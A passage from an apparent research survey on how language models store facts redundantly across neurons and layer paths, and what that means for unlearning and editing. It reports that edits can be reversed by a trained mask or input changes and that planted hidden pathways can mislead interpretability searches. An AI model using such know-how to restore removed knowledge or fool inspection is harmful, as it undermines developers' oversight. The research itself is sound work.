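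*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) questions whether neurons are the right unit. Models hold more facts than they have neurons, so each neuron must serve several facts, and each fact may be spread over many neurons. The paper instead uses features, which are directions in a layer's activity that a small separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to find. Two stores of the same fact that share neurons could in principle appear as two features, but suppressing whole neurons would not separate them.

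*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports the most damaging recent test. It repeated the basic experiment on 20 factual prompts, zeroing the 20 neurons with the highest integrated-gradient scores for each. If those neurons held the fact, the right answer should have become less likely, but it became more likely in 17 of the 20 cases, by up to 24 percentage points, and clearly less likely in only one. On average, about seven of the 20 neurons came from a set of 27 that recurred across unrelated facts. The paper links this set to a mechanism that mainly helps the model predict function words and makes it somewhat worse at rare factual completions. A neuron can score highly for such a fact because it influences almost every prediction.

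The experiment used only twenty prompts and zeroed one set of neurons per prompt instead of testing groups against each other, so it doesn't directly contradict the GPT-2 averages. Nobody seems to have repeated the group test on a newer model, and the 2025 version still uses GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B. Hochman and colleagues have since found alternative paths for the same fact at the level of whole layers, but it is unclear whether the models use these paths in a normal run.

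## Alternative routes through the layers for one fact

The neurons that Chen and colleagues grouped are mostly in the middle and final layers, so they may only amplify an answer produced elsewhere. Hochman and colleagues studied the processing of the subject's tokens, where that answer should originate. They asked which layers must process "Angela Merkel" before a model can answer "German", and whether other layers could substitute for them.

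The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. Each model was tested on 2,000 CounterFact prompts with a one-token answer that it already got right. The interventions change only the vectors at the subject's tokens, such as those for "Angela Merkel". The rest of the prompt runs as usual, and its tokens can attend to the changed vectors.

### Locking the subject's vector

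The first operation, called lock, shows how early processing of the subject can stop. It takes one layer's output at the subject's tokens and feeds it to every later layer at those positions, so other tokens that attend to "Merkel" get the same vector in all of those layers. If the model still answers "German", it did not need to process the name further. In the paper's illustration, locking too early makes the model predict a generic word such as "The".

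Hochman and colleagues locked each layer in turn, from the bottom up, and defined the endpoint as the first layer that preserved the answer when locked. For the Merkel prompt this is layer 9. The average endpoint was 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, though for some facts it was as late as layer 15 or 20. These depths fit the standard account, in which early layers look up the fact. But the test only checks that "German" is still the top word, so later layers may normally increase its lead over other words.

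### Searching for a minimal path

The second operation, isolate, tests whether a few chosen layers are enough. It needs another prompt whose subject is of the same kind and has the same number of tokens, but whose answer is different. For Merkel the researchers used "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which the model completes with "English". To test a path made up of layers 4 and 8, they do the following at the subject's tokens:

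1. Give layer 4 Merkel's embedding, the vector that exists before any layer has run.
2. Give layer 8 the output of layer 4.
3. Give every other layer below layer 8 the vectors from the Gates prompt.

Layers above 8 then continue from layer 8's output. Any token that attends to the subject in a skipped layer gets information about Gates, so an answer of "German" means that the path layers supplied enough information about Merkel to outweigh it.

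A layer can accept input from several layers below because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Here, layer 8 receives only Merkel's embedding and what layer 4 added to it. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) found that the middle layers of a model seem to share a common representation space, which would also make skipping layers easier.

The search for a path is greedy, so it always makes the longest jump that works. In the Merkel example, sending the embedding straight to layer 5 produces "English", but sending it to layer 4 produces "German". No higher layer gives that answer, so layer 4 joins the path. From there, the longest jump that works is to layer 8. A jump works only if the model answers correctly both when the layers above run normally and when the subject's vector is locked from the endpoint (layer 9) onward. The search ends when it reaches the endpoint, or earlier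 if locking the path's latest output gives the right answer.

This procedure replaces the subject's processing and then restores parts of it. As with the OR gate, this is a better way to find alternative routes than removing one component at a time.

Each layer is on the path because every attempt to skip it failed, so Hochman and colleagues call the path minimal. Layer 4 is therefore necessary for this path, but the model may have another path that doesn't use it.

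### Primary and alternative paths

The paths from this first search are the primary paths. To look for alternatives, the researchers repeated the search without the endpoint limit, so a path could extend as far as the last layer. The second search found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen.

| Average per path | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
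|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Final layer of the path | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |

Since the embedding counts as a step, the average primary path in Llama has about five layers. Nearly all paths have at least two, so a single layer rarely does the whole job. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* had conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact. That may be true of where a fact could be written, but it isn't how these two models appear to recall the facts they learned in training. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the need for several steps may also explain why locating a fact is a poor guide to where an edit will work, a mismatch reported by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

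The paper's title calls retrieval "non-contiguous", which describes Qwen better than Llama. In Qwen, 78.6% of primary paths skip at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in Llama. For the other two-thirds of the facts, Llama's primary path is its first few layers in order.

The alternative paths are deeper partly because the search takes the longest jump available and can jump further once the limit is gone. Their greater length is more informative, because they need three or four more layers of processing than the primary paths in Llama, and two or three more in Qwen, even though they skip many more layers.

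The depth at which alternative paths end also depends on the method. In a control experiment, Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with the latest vector from the path itself instead of vectors for Gates. The average path lengths changed by less than half a step, but the alternative paths ended about three to four layers later, on average at layer 17.73 in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen. Llama's use of layers 27 to 30 rose from 1–3% of paths to 9–15%. The researchers suspect that conflicting information about Gates had forced the model to compute the answer earlier. Because the endpoint of an alternative path changes with the method, it can't be taken as the location of a second copy of the fact.

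Broad relations, such as a place's continent, sometimes took fewer layers than specific ones, such as a company's headquarters, but this order changed between models and between primary and alternative paths. Hochman and colleagues take the change as a sign that alternative paths process the subject differently, rather than just repeating the primary steps deeper in the model. They describe the pattern as anecdotal, so this is weak evidence.

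### Hybrid paths

The researchers then joined the beginning of a fact's primary path to the end of its alternative path. For instance, if the primary path uses layers 2, 4 and 5 and the alternative uses layers 3, 7, 10 and 13, one hybrid would use layers 2, 4, 10 and 13. At least one hybrid gave the right answer for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. The average number of successful hybrids per prompt was 2.75 in Llama and 4.13 in Qwen.

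Hybrids increase the number of paths, but they are also a reason to doubt that the paths are separate. If layer 10 can follow layer 4 as well as layer 7, the two paths must produce vectors similar enough at that point for the same later layers to use. In some hybrids, one layer replaced several from the other path. Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections lead training to form many overlapping, relatively shallow sub-networks, and such overlap should allow hybrids to work. Counting the primary path, the alternative and the hybrid above as three copies of a fact would count layers 2, 4, 10 and 13 twice each.

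The search certainly misses other paths. Llama's 32 layers have more than four billion subsets, and the greedy procedure follows only one sequence of choices for each limit. Hochman and colleagues tried two limits, the endpoint and the last layer, and suggest that trying those in between could reveal many more paths. They therefore describe their result as a lower bound on redundancy, but it applies only to the number of paths and doesn't show that the model stores more than one copy of the fact.

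### What the finished vector can do alone

If a path ended by writing the complete fact into the subject's vector, that vector should be enough for the rest of the model to produce the right answer. Hochman and colleagues tested this by inserting the path's final output at the subject's tokens in different layers. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model then failed to answer correctly.

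| What the subject's tokens contain | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel along the path, Gates in all layers above it | 99.5% | 95.0% | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Gates up to the end of the path, the finished Merkel vector above it | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.1% | 76.9% |
| The finished vector in the path layers and above, Gates in the skipped layers | 34.5% | 48.3% | 53.2% | 64.6% |
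| The finished vector in every layer | 37.0% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 78.7% |

In the first row, overwriting the finished vector almost always destroys the answer. So when the path ends, the rest of the prompt usually still has to read "German" from the subject's tokens. This result is consistent with the existence of deeper alternatives, because the intervention puts Gates into every later layer and so blocks them as well. It therefore doesn't test whether an alternative path could take over from the primary one.

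In the second row, the finished vector is available to all later layers, yet Llama fails on 44.5% of prompts with primary paths and 76.6% with alternatives. One possible reason is that tokens after the name pick up information about Gates in the lower layers and retain it. This can't be the only reason, because Llama still fails on 37% of prompts in the last row, where Gates doesn't appear at all. Early layers may also handle a finished vector badly, because they normally receive something close to a raw embedding. In Qwen, giving the early layers the finished vector did slightly more damage than giving them Gates. These failure rates therefore reflect both missing information and unusual input.

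Hochman and colleagues conclude that a path often works as a unit, with its earlier vectors also contributing to the prediction. To check this, they gave one path layer at a time the Gates vector as input but restored the layer's normal output at the subject's tokens. If the answer stays the same, the layer only prepares the vector for the next step of the path. If it changes, other tokens must be reading information about Merkel at that layer. The answer changed for at least one layer in 50.1% of primary paths and 80.6% of alternatives in Llama, and in 63.8% and 82.4% in Qwen.

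About 15% of all paths needed such a transfer in the first layer. The researchers hadn't expected this, because the model should not have looked up anyone's mother tongue by then. The other tokens presumably pick up the name, or part of it, in that layer.

### Two paths to one copy

If the tokens after "Merkel" can pick up the name, some of the lookup might also happen there. Hochman and colleagues did not intervene on those tokens in any experiment, so a store that operates at those positions would have remained intact. The primary and alternative paths could then be two ways of delivering Merkel's identity to a single store of "German". *Back Attention* (2025) reports evidence for this kind of storage. In its account, layers 7 to 20 store knowledge about a subject's general features, and layers 20 to 31 store knowledge that combines those features with a relation to give an answer.

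A result from Hochman and colleagues counts somewhat against this explanation. They inserted vectors from the paths into an unrelated prompt designed to make the model write out the name of whatever the vector represents. For subjects with names of several tokens, the full name appeared for only 12.9% of Llama's primary paths and 9.1% of its alternative paths, and even less often in Qwen. If the paths mainly delivered the name, it should be easier to recover. But the model may still identify Merkel at the later tokens from a vector that this prompt can't turn back into words.

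The two paths may also rely on the same stored copy of the fact at the subject's tokens. The 80% figure counts any alternative path that isn't identical to the primary one, even if the two share most of their layers. Suppose the primary path consists of layers 1, 2 and 4, and the alternative of layers 2, 7, 10 and 12. Layer 2 might load "German" from its weights while the other layers only prepare the name for lookup or make the result easier to read. Hochman and colleagues allow for all three roles. Both paths would then depend on one copy of the fact, and removing it from layer 2 would block them both.

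The paper reports how often each layer appears across all the paths, and the alternative paths clearly use deeper layers than the primary ones. But it doesn't report how many layers the two paths for a given fact share, and the averages aren't enough to work this out. In Llama, an alternative path skips 6.46 layers on average and a primary path contains about 4.9, so a typical alternative could avoid the whole primary path or share most of it.

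Sets of neurons that are not identical can still be far from fully separate, as Yavuz (2026) showed in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*. The experiment used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from him to the villain, Scar. Replacing the activity of 12 selected neurons with their activity on the first step alone often changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and looked for pairs of minimal subsets that changed the answer without sharing a neuron. Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed the answer, such pairs existed for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. For the Lion King question in the Qwen model, Yavuz checked the written answers for four different subsets, all of which included the same two neurons.

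These subsets redirect an answer and don't have to supply a fact, so the proportions aren't evidence about Hochman and colleagues' paths. The same method could still be applied to those paths by searching for an alternative that uses none of the primary path's layers. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that finding more than one sufficient circuit is common even in very small networks, so a second path is much weaker evidence of redundant storage than a fully separate one.

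Even a fully separate path could give the right answer without a second copy of the specific fact. "Merkel" is a German-looking surname, and a model could answer "German" from that alone. In many CounterFact relations, the name offers a similar clue. The search may favor such guesses, because it keeps the deepest jump that happens to produce the right word. Repeating the search with facts that the name gives no clue to, such as the year an organization was founded, would show how much guessing affects the results.

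### Whether the intact model uses the deeper paths

Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether either model uses the deeper layers to process the subject in an ordinary run. The alternative paths might be leftovers from training that work only when an intervention forces the subject through them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such a component or route a hidden pathway, which is inactive on normal inputs but affects the output once an intervention puts the model into an unusual state.

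Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily such pathways can mislead a search. In four models, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then ran an automated search for interventions that would change a pronoun's gender. When the planted pathways worked through visibly abnormal neuron activity, they accounted for 81–100% of the search's successes. Hochman and colleagues' search also selects whatever gives the right answer, so it could have the same weakness.

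Hidden pathways seem to be less common in unaltered models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the figure was about 30% in one test of subject–verb agreement, where the search could not use the directions that normally carry the information. These were grammar tasks, and the check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its usual range. The results show that the concern is realistic, but they don't settle whether it applies to the paths for Merkel.

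Some evidence suggests that ordinary recall involves processing at the subject's tokens beyond the first few layers. Niwa and colleagues took the vector at the last subject token from a prompt about one year and inserted it into the same prompt about another year. The model then favored the answer for the first year, and the effect was strongest in the middle layers. One of their four models was Llama 3.1 8B, whose average endpoint in Hochman and colleagues' experiment was below layer 5. Facts that change with time may need more processing than a fixed fact like Merkel's mother tongue, and the result doesn't show that the middle layers look up the same fact again.

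Training could also lead a model to store some facts at two depths. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" without writing down the intermediate step, a model has to look up Bob's mother and then look up her boss in a later layer, because it can't return to an earlier one. To also answer questions whose first step is looking up the mother's boss, it needs that fact in an early layer too. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) tested this on small models with up to 15 million parameters, using facts about fictional people.

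Johnston and colleagues rely on an estimate that a fully trained model can hold about 2 bits of information per parameter. For 1,000 people with 17 relations each, identifying the person in each relation takes about 10 bits, so storing all the relations once takes about 170,000 bits, or 85,000 parameters, and storing them twice takes 170,000 parameters. (This leaves out the people's names and other properties.) The measured capacity fitted double storage best for models that answered two-step questions directly, and fitted single storage for models that wrote out the intermediate answer. The researchers don't consider this conclusive, and their attempts to read the intermediate answers from the models' internal vectors failed.

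Larger models don't seem to repeat all their facts in this way. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), researchers looked at two-step questions that a model had answered wrongly and fed vectors from later layers back into earlier ones. This often produced the right answer, which suggests that the later layers lacked knowledge that the earlier ones had. Another possibility is that the later layers had the knowledge but there were too few layers left to use it. An alternative path in Llama takes more than eight layers on average, so a lookup that starts near the top of the model might not have enough layers left to finish.

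### A different place from self-repair

Hochman and colleagues compare their alternative routes to backup heads and the hydra effect. In the hydra effect experiments, McGrath and colleagues ablated layers only at the last token. Hochman and colleagues instead replaced the subject's vectors in many of the layers that do the lookup, and the model could still answer, so their experiment bears more directly on how many times a model stores a fact.

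The results from Hochman and colleagues are also weaker evidence of repair. They measured only whether the model ranked the right word first, not how much each layer contributed to it, so the layers on an alternative path might do the same work in every run rather than change their behavior when the primary path fails. However, the heads and MLP layers at the last token could still respond to the altered subject, and some of the successful paths may have depended on self-repair there.

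Editing the weights would create different conditions from either experiment. Isolate sends Merkel's vector directly from one path layer to the next, skipping the layers in between. After an edit to layer 4, all the other layers would still run in order, and the deeper ones would receive layer 4's altered output. They might recover "German" from the rest of the vector, or the altered output might lead them to another answer.

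## Counting the places an unlearning edit must reach

To delete "German" as Angela Merkel's mother tongue, a developer needs to know how many components an edit must disable to block every path to the answer. That number can differ from the number of copies of the fact. A theorem from graph theory gives this number for simple networks. Nobody seems to have applied the theorem to stored facts, so the graphs, worked counts and limits on copies below are theoretical reasoning unless they come from a named study.

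### Stores, readers and cuts

In a graph of the model, each component is a point with an arrow to every later component that uses its output. The arrows lead from the subject's name to the stores, then to the readers, then to the output. A path is any route along the arrows from the name to the output. A cut is a set of components whose removal blocks every path.

By Menger's theorem, which Karl Menger proved in 1927, the number of components in the smallest cut equals the largest possible number of disjoint paths, meaning paths with no component in common. A single removal can't block two disjoint paths, so an edit needs at least one removal for each. Less obviously, one removal for each is always enough if the editor chooses the right components, however many overlapping paths the graph also contains.

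Here are the counts for two simple designs:

| | One store, three readers | Two stores, both feeding the same three readers |
|---|---|---|
| All paths | 3 | 6 |
| Disjoint paths | 1 | 2 |
| Removals needed at the stores | 1 | 2 |
| Removals needed at the readers | 3 | 3 |

In the first design, every path runs through the one store, so no two paths are disjoint. In the second, the extra store doubles the number of paths but adds only one disjoint path. Disabling one store and two readers isn't enough in this design, because the other store still reaches the output through the third reader.

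The difference between paths and disjoint paths matters for the alternative layer paths that Hochman and colleagues found for most facts. The earlier example had a primary path (layers 2, 4 and 5), an alternative (3, 7, 10 and 13) and a hybrid (2, 4, 10 and 13). At most two of them are disjoint, and removing layers 2 and 3 blocks all three. It would also block any other hybrid that starts with either layer, so having many hybrids needn't make the edit larger.

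The smallest cut can also be much smaller than the number of copies. If five stores all feed one reader, disabling that reader blocks the answer, so the smallest cut is one. But that only suppresses the fact, and to remove it the edit has to disable all five stores. The number of disjoint paths still gives a minimum for the number of stores. Disjoint paths can't share a store, so a model with three of them for a fact has at least three stores of it.

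Chen, Cao and colleagues counted up to 17 neuron groups for one fact in LLaMA2-7B. Removing that fact would take 17 edits if each group stores it separately, but only one if all 17 read it from the same earlier store.

### When contributions add up

In this kind of graph, any one intact path is enough to give the answer, as in the OR gate described earlier. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, also describe AND gates, which need all of their inputs, and ADDER gates, in which each input contributes a share. They show that breaking a circuit with the fewest removals requires removing one input from each AND gate but every input from each OR and ADDER gate.

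They identified the gates in GPT-2 Small by comparing a search that removes connections with one that restores them. Removal tends to miss OR inputs and restoration tends to miss AND inputs, so they classed a connection as an OR input if only the restoration search found it, an AND input if only the removal search found it, and an ADDER input if both did.

To check the labels, the team removed one or two inputs to the same component on the indirect-object task. Removing one input to an OR gate had little effect. For AND gates, removing two inputs did about as much damage as removing one, while for ADDER gates, removing two did considerably more damage than removing one. The OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, as expected of backups.

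ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than the other two kinds. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, also expects that multiple causes in neural networks usually add together, each making a measurable difference. It remains unclear how common each kind of gate is, because one search method found the three kinds in nearly equal numbers and another found far more ADDER inputs. None of the tasks involved recalling a stored fact.

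If contributions add up, the number of removals depends on the margin. Suppose "German" leads "English" by 6 logits, and three stores each contribute 4 logits to that lead:

| Stores removed | Lead of "German" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 |
| 3 | −6 |

Removing two stores changes the answer, but the third still holds the fact, and a prompt that favors "German" by another 3 logits would bring that answer back.

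Menger's theorem gives the wrong number of removals here. Any two of the three stores are enough to produce the right answer, and any two such pairs share a store. The maximum number of disjoint sets that can each produce the answer is therefore one, which suggests that removing one store should change the answer, but it takes two. When the contributions of components add up, the number of such disjoint sets is only a lower bound on how many components an edit must remove.

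### The unit and the prompts

The count also depends on the unit. For example, a fact might have two stores, one made up of 30 neurons in MLP layer 4 and the other of 20 neurons in MLP layer 6. An edit then has to reach two layers, or up to 50 neurons, since a store could fail before all of its neurons are gone. If each neuron writes to a residual stream of 4,000 numbers through 4,000 weights, the same edit may change up to 200,000 weights. If three heads read the two stores and two of these heads are in the same attention layer, the readers count as three heads or two layers.

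Counting in coarse units can miss copies of a fact. If two copies were in layer 4, removing that layer would disable both, and a layer-by-layer experiment would count one place. Removing the layer would also disable everything else it does, so a small count of layers doesn't mean a small edit. Hochman and colleagues counted paths through layers, while Chen, Cao and colleagues counted groups of neurons, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

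The size of the smallest cut depends just as much on the set of prompts. If a model stores the link from Canada to Ottawa separately from the link from Ottawa to Canada, a prompt in either direction has a smallest cut of one, but blocking both prompts takes two removals. In general, the smallest cut for a set of prompts is at least the largest of the single-prompt cuts and at most their sum.

A model doesn't always need to store both directions of a fact in full. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained very small transformers on made-up facts to find the narrowest model that could memorize each set. Some sets contained only symmetric relations, such as "is a sibling of", with both directions included. From 360 facts upward, these sets fitted into narrower models than equally large sets of unrelated facts, so the models must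 have used the symmetry to save some space. The advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size. How much storage the two directions share may therefore depend on the details of training.

### Why the cut is hard to find

If the full graph of components were known, standard network-flow methods could find the smallest cut quickly. But researchers have to discover the graph by disabling components, and the number of combinations to test grows very fast with the number disabled at once. One hundred components form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million sets of four. The 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples.

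The kind of redundancy determines whether a search has to go through these combinations. Mueller explains this with a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment, and either one alone would have broken the bottle, philosophers call it overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, Suzy's throw preempts Billy's.

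Mueller classifies backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption. A researcher can find the first component by ablation, then keep it disabled while looking for the next. Conditional co-ablation is based on this idea. Finding four stores that take over from one another among 100 components takes at most 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 = 394 ablations. With overdetermination, there may be no visible first component. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model. The OR gates in GPT-2 Small might be examples, but removing one input does little damage under either overdetermination or preemption, so that test doesn't distinguish between them.

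Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that it is NP-complete to find a set of neurons, no larger than a given size, whose removal changes a network's output. No method can therefore solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size, unless P = NP, which is still an open question. Looking for a set that is close to the smallest doesn't avoid this difficulty.

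It is feasible to test only a short list of suspected components, checking whether the output stays the same whichever few of them one removes. The computation required grows exponentially with the length of the list, but not with the size of the network. Twenty components have about a million subsets, and thirty have about a billion. For unlearning, the weakness of this check is that it cannot detect a store of the fact outside the list.

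Adolfi and colleagues proved these results for networks made up only of MLP layers, and for the worst case. A trained language model might have a structure that makes the search easier, although they say the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

A search that finds most copies of a fact can still often miss at least one. Suppose each fact has four copies and a search finds each copy with an independent probability of 0.9. The chance of finding all four is 0.9⁴, or 66%. An edit based on this search would disable 90% of the copies on average but leave about a third of the facts in the model. To find all four copies 95% of the time, the search would have to find each one with a probability of 98.7%.

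Real copies may not be independent. If they look alike, a search that finds one will probably find the others, and the chance of complete success could approach 90%. But a search that examines only MLP neurons will always miss a copy in an attention head.

### Overwriting and removal

Editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT change a single MLP layer or a few neighboring ones, and the model then usually gives the new answer. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) ask in *One Mask to Rule Them All* how this can work if models retrieve facts through redundant pathways. There is a simple explanation even if a fact is stored in several places.

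To overwrite an answer, an edit only has to outweigh it. Suppose two stores each add 4 to the logit of "German". An edit in one layer that adds 10 to the logit of "English" puts "English" ahead by 2, and an edit that adds 18 would give the same lead against four stores. More copies therefore require a stronger edit, but still in only one layer. Removing "German" requires editing every store, because any store the edit misses still adds 4 to the logit. Overwriting is also easier to undo than removal. If anything halves the signal for "English" from 10 to 5, the two untouched stores, which together add 8, put "German" ahead again.

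Holmov and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT make the edited layer write such a strong signal that attention in later layers concentrates on it. One of their example edits makes a model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. In GPT-2 XL, the original answers had a mean probability of 0.045 before editing, while the new answers had a mean probability of 0.87 after a ROME edit and 0.61 after a MEMIT edit.

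The team then trained one mask, a fixed pattern of weights to set to zero, to undo many different edits. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the mask zeroed 10% of the edited layer's weights. On edits not used in training, the edited model preferred the original answer for 82% of facts with the mask and 0.2% without it. For MEMIT, the figures were 74% and 7.2%. The mask contained no information about these facts, so the edited model must still have had most of them. However, the test facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts.

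*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) reports similar recovery from changing only the model's input. The method recovered 80% of the original facts it was tested on, across three models and five editing techniques.

These recoveries, like the return of unlearned facts, don't require a second copy of the fact. The old association may survive in the edited layer itself, where the new signal overrides it until something weakens the edit. The successful edits also don't show that a fact is stored in only one place.

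### Why a 70% repair rate is not a count

McGrath and colleagues found that later layers restored about 70% of the logit that an ablated middle layer had contributed. It's tempting to turn this into a number of copies. If removing one of several equal copies costs 30% of the answer, there must be slightly more than three. But the repair rate measures how much other components change, which has no fixed relation to how many stores exist. In these invented cases, reader A always contributes 10 logits, and an ablation then disables it:

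| Design | What happens without A | Self-repair | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store; late neurons cancel 70% of A's output | The cancellation stops | 70% | 1 |
| One store; reader B is a backup for A | B contributes 7 | 70% | 1 |
| Two stores; B reads from the second | B contributes 7 | 70% | 2 |
| Five stores, each with its own reader | The other four readers do not change | 0% | 5 |

The same repair rate can come from one copy of a fact or two, and the design with the most copies shows no repair. To turn a repair rate into a count of copies, a researcher would also need to know which components responded and which store each one reads, and that information would make the rate unnecessary.

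### How many copies would fit

A model has a limited number of weights, so it can't store everything many times over. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much fits. They trained models on biographies of invented people whose birth dates, universities and other attributes were random, so the models had to memorize them. The researchers calculated the smallest number of bits that could encode what each model had learned and divided it by the number of parameters.

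When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models must store knowledge very compactly.

A limit on copies follows from these numbers, although Allen-Zhu and Li don't derive it. If a model keeps k full copies of every fact in separate weights, and the facts amount to 2 bits per parameter, the copies take up at least 2k bits per parameter. A weight rounded to 8 bits can't hold more than 8, so k is at most 4. Four copies would leave no room for grammar or anything else, so the real limit must be lower.

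In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give a tighter figure. Their models memorized random sequences at 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. Doubling the precision added little, so most of a weight's nominal bits seem unusable for storage. If about 3.6 bits per parameter are usable and one copy of the facts takes 2, two full copies would not fit. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different data and models.

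The estimates also vary a good deal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for data with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits for a small set of trainable weights added to an existing model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned too little to reach full capacity. Yet they measured only 2.04 to 2.19 bits on their own larger datasets when they counted every parameter.

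That last figure depends heavily on which parameters one counts. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts, and the model that memorized it had only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which holds one vector for each entity. At about 14 bits per fact, each of those parameters would have to store roughly 150 bits, far more than a parameter can hold, so most of the information must have been in the table. A large language model builds most names from tokens that it also uses in other words, so it can't keep all the facts about a person in a single embedding vector.

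Capacity limits the number of copies a model can hold only if the model is nearly full. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A model that has learned only half as much as it could hold has room for a second copy of everything. In practice, much of the capacity may go to other material. When only one in eight training tokens was useful and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20.

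The argument also limits the average number of copies per fact, not the number for any particular fact. A birth date in the synthetic biographies has 67,200 possible values, so storing one takes about 16 bits, the capacity of 8 parameters. Ten copies would need 80 parameters out of several billion. A model could easily store a famous person's mother tongue ten times and most other facts once.

Copies can also be partial or share weights. For example, a single rule that guesses "German" from a surname can cover thousands of people, so it takes almost no storage per person. That rule could still supply the right answer after an edit has removed the specific fact about Merkel.

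A stored fact can survive damage even without a second copy. Suppose a model split a 16-bit date into four pieces of 4 bits and added a fifth piece that records, for each bit position, whether the other four pieces have an odd or even number of ones. Any four pieces would be enough to reconstruct the date, so an edit would have to destroy at least two of the five, just as it would have to reach two places with two full copies. But the five pieces take up 20 bits, while two copies would take 32. Nobody has shown that language models store facts this way, but the example shows that a limit on the number of full copies does not limit the number of places an edit must reach.

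## What unlearning and editing experiments show about surviving routes

An ablation removes a component once, so if a backup takes over, the model still gives the answer. Most unlearning methods instead train the model against the answer for many steps, and each step weakens whatever still produces the answer on the training prompts. If a backup becomes active after the first few steps, later steps weaken it too. If this is right, the redundancy in ablation experiments may be less of an obstacle to unlearning than it seems. The exception is a backup that stays inactive on the training prompts, because it doesn't contribute to the answers that training penalizes.

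### Which components training can reach

Suppose reader A adds 10 to the logit of "German", and its backup, reader B, adds nothing while A works. As training weakens A, B begins to contribute, and training then weakens B as well. Suppose also that a third component, C, raises the logit of "German" only in multiple-choice questions, while all the training prompts are unfinished sentences. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, and a weight that carries a neuron's output forward has a gradient of zero when the neuron is inactive. If C's neurons are inactive on every training prompt, unlearning leaves them unchanged, although C could still stop working if it depends on an earlier component that training has damaged. Distillation, which trains a fresh model on the unlearned model's outputs, is meant to avoid leaving components like C intact.

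Training can also stop pushing before it has dealt with every active component. Let p be the probability of "German", with the other words' logits held fixed. One common unlearning loss, based on log(1 − p), pushes the logit of "German" down in proportion to p. Gradient ascent, which simply reverses ordinary training, pushes it down in proportion to 1 − p:

| Probability of "German" | Push with the log(1 − p) loss | Push with gradient ascent |
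|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the first loss, the gradient nearly vanishes once the model stops giving the answer, even if an active store still adds 4 to the answer's logit. With gradient ascent, the gradient grows, but training can meet the objective by suppressing "German" more and more strongly, which leaves the store intact.

Duplicate stores may even be harder for training to change than single ones. In the OR gate described earlier, for example, both inputs have a gradient of zero. If a later reader multiplies the gate's output by a weight, that weight has a nonzero gradient, so training would shrink it until the answer disappeared, leaving both stores unchanged. Real duplicates are rarely perfectly interchangeable, but the closer they are to it, the more training changes the readers they share rather than the stores themselves.

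This theoretical reasoning predicts that unlearned facts should remain retrievable mostly through prompts unlike those used for unlearning, and that unlearning should change the components that read facts more than the components that store them.

### Edits that succeed away from the traced location

If a fact had one important location, an edit there should work better than an edit elsewhere. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They located each fact by causal tracing, which has three steps:

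1. Run the prompt normally and record the probability of the right answer. For the city where the Space Needle stands, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the subject's embedding and run the prompt again. The probability fell to 0.001.
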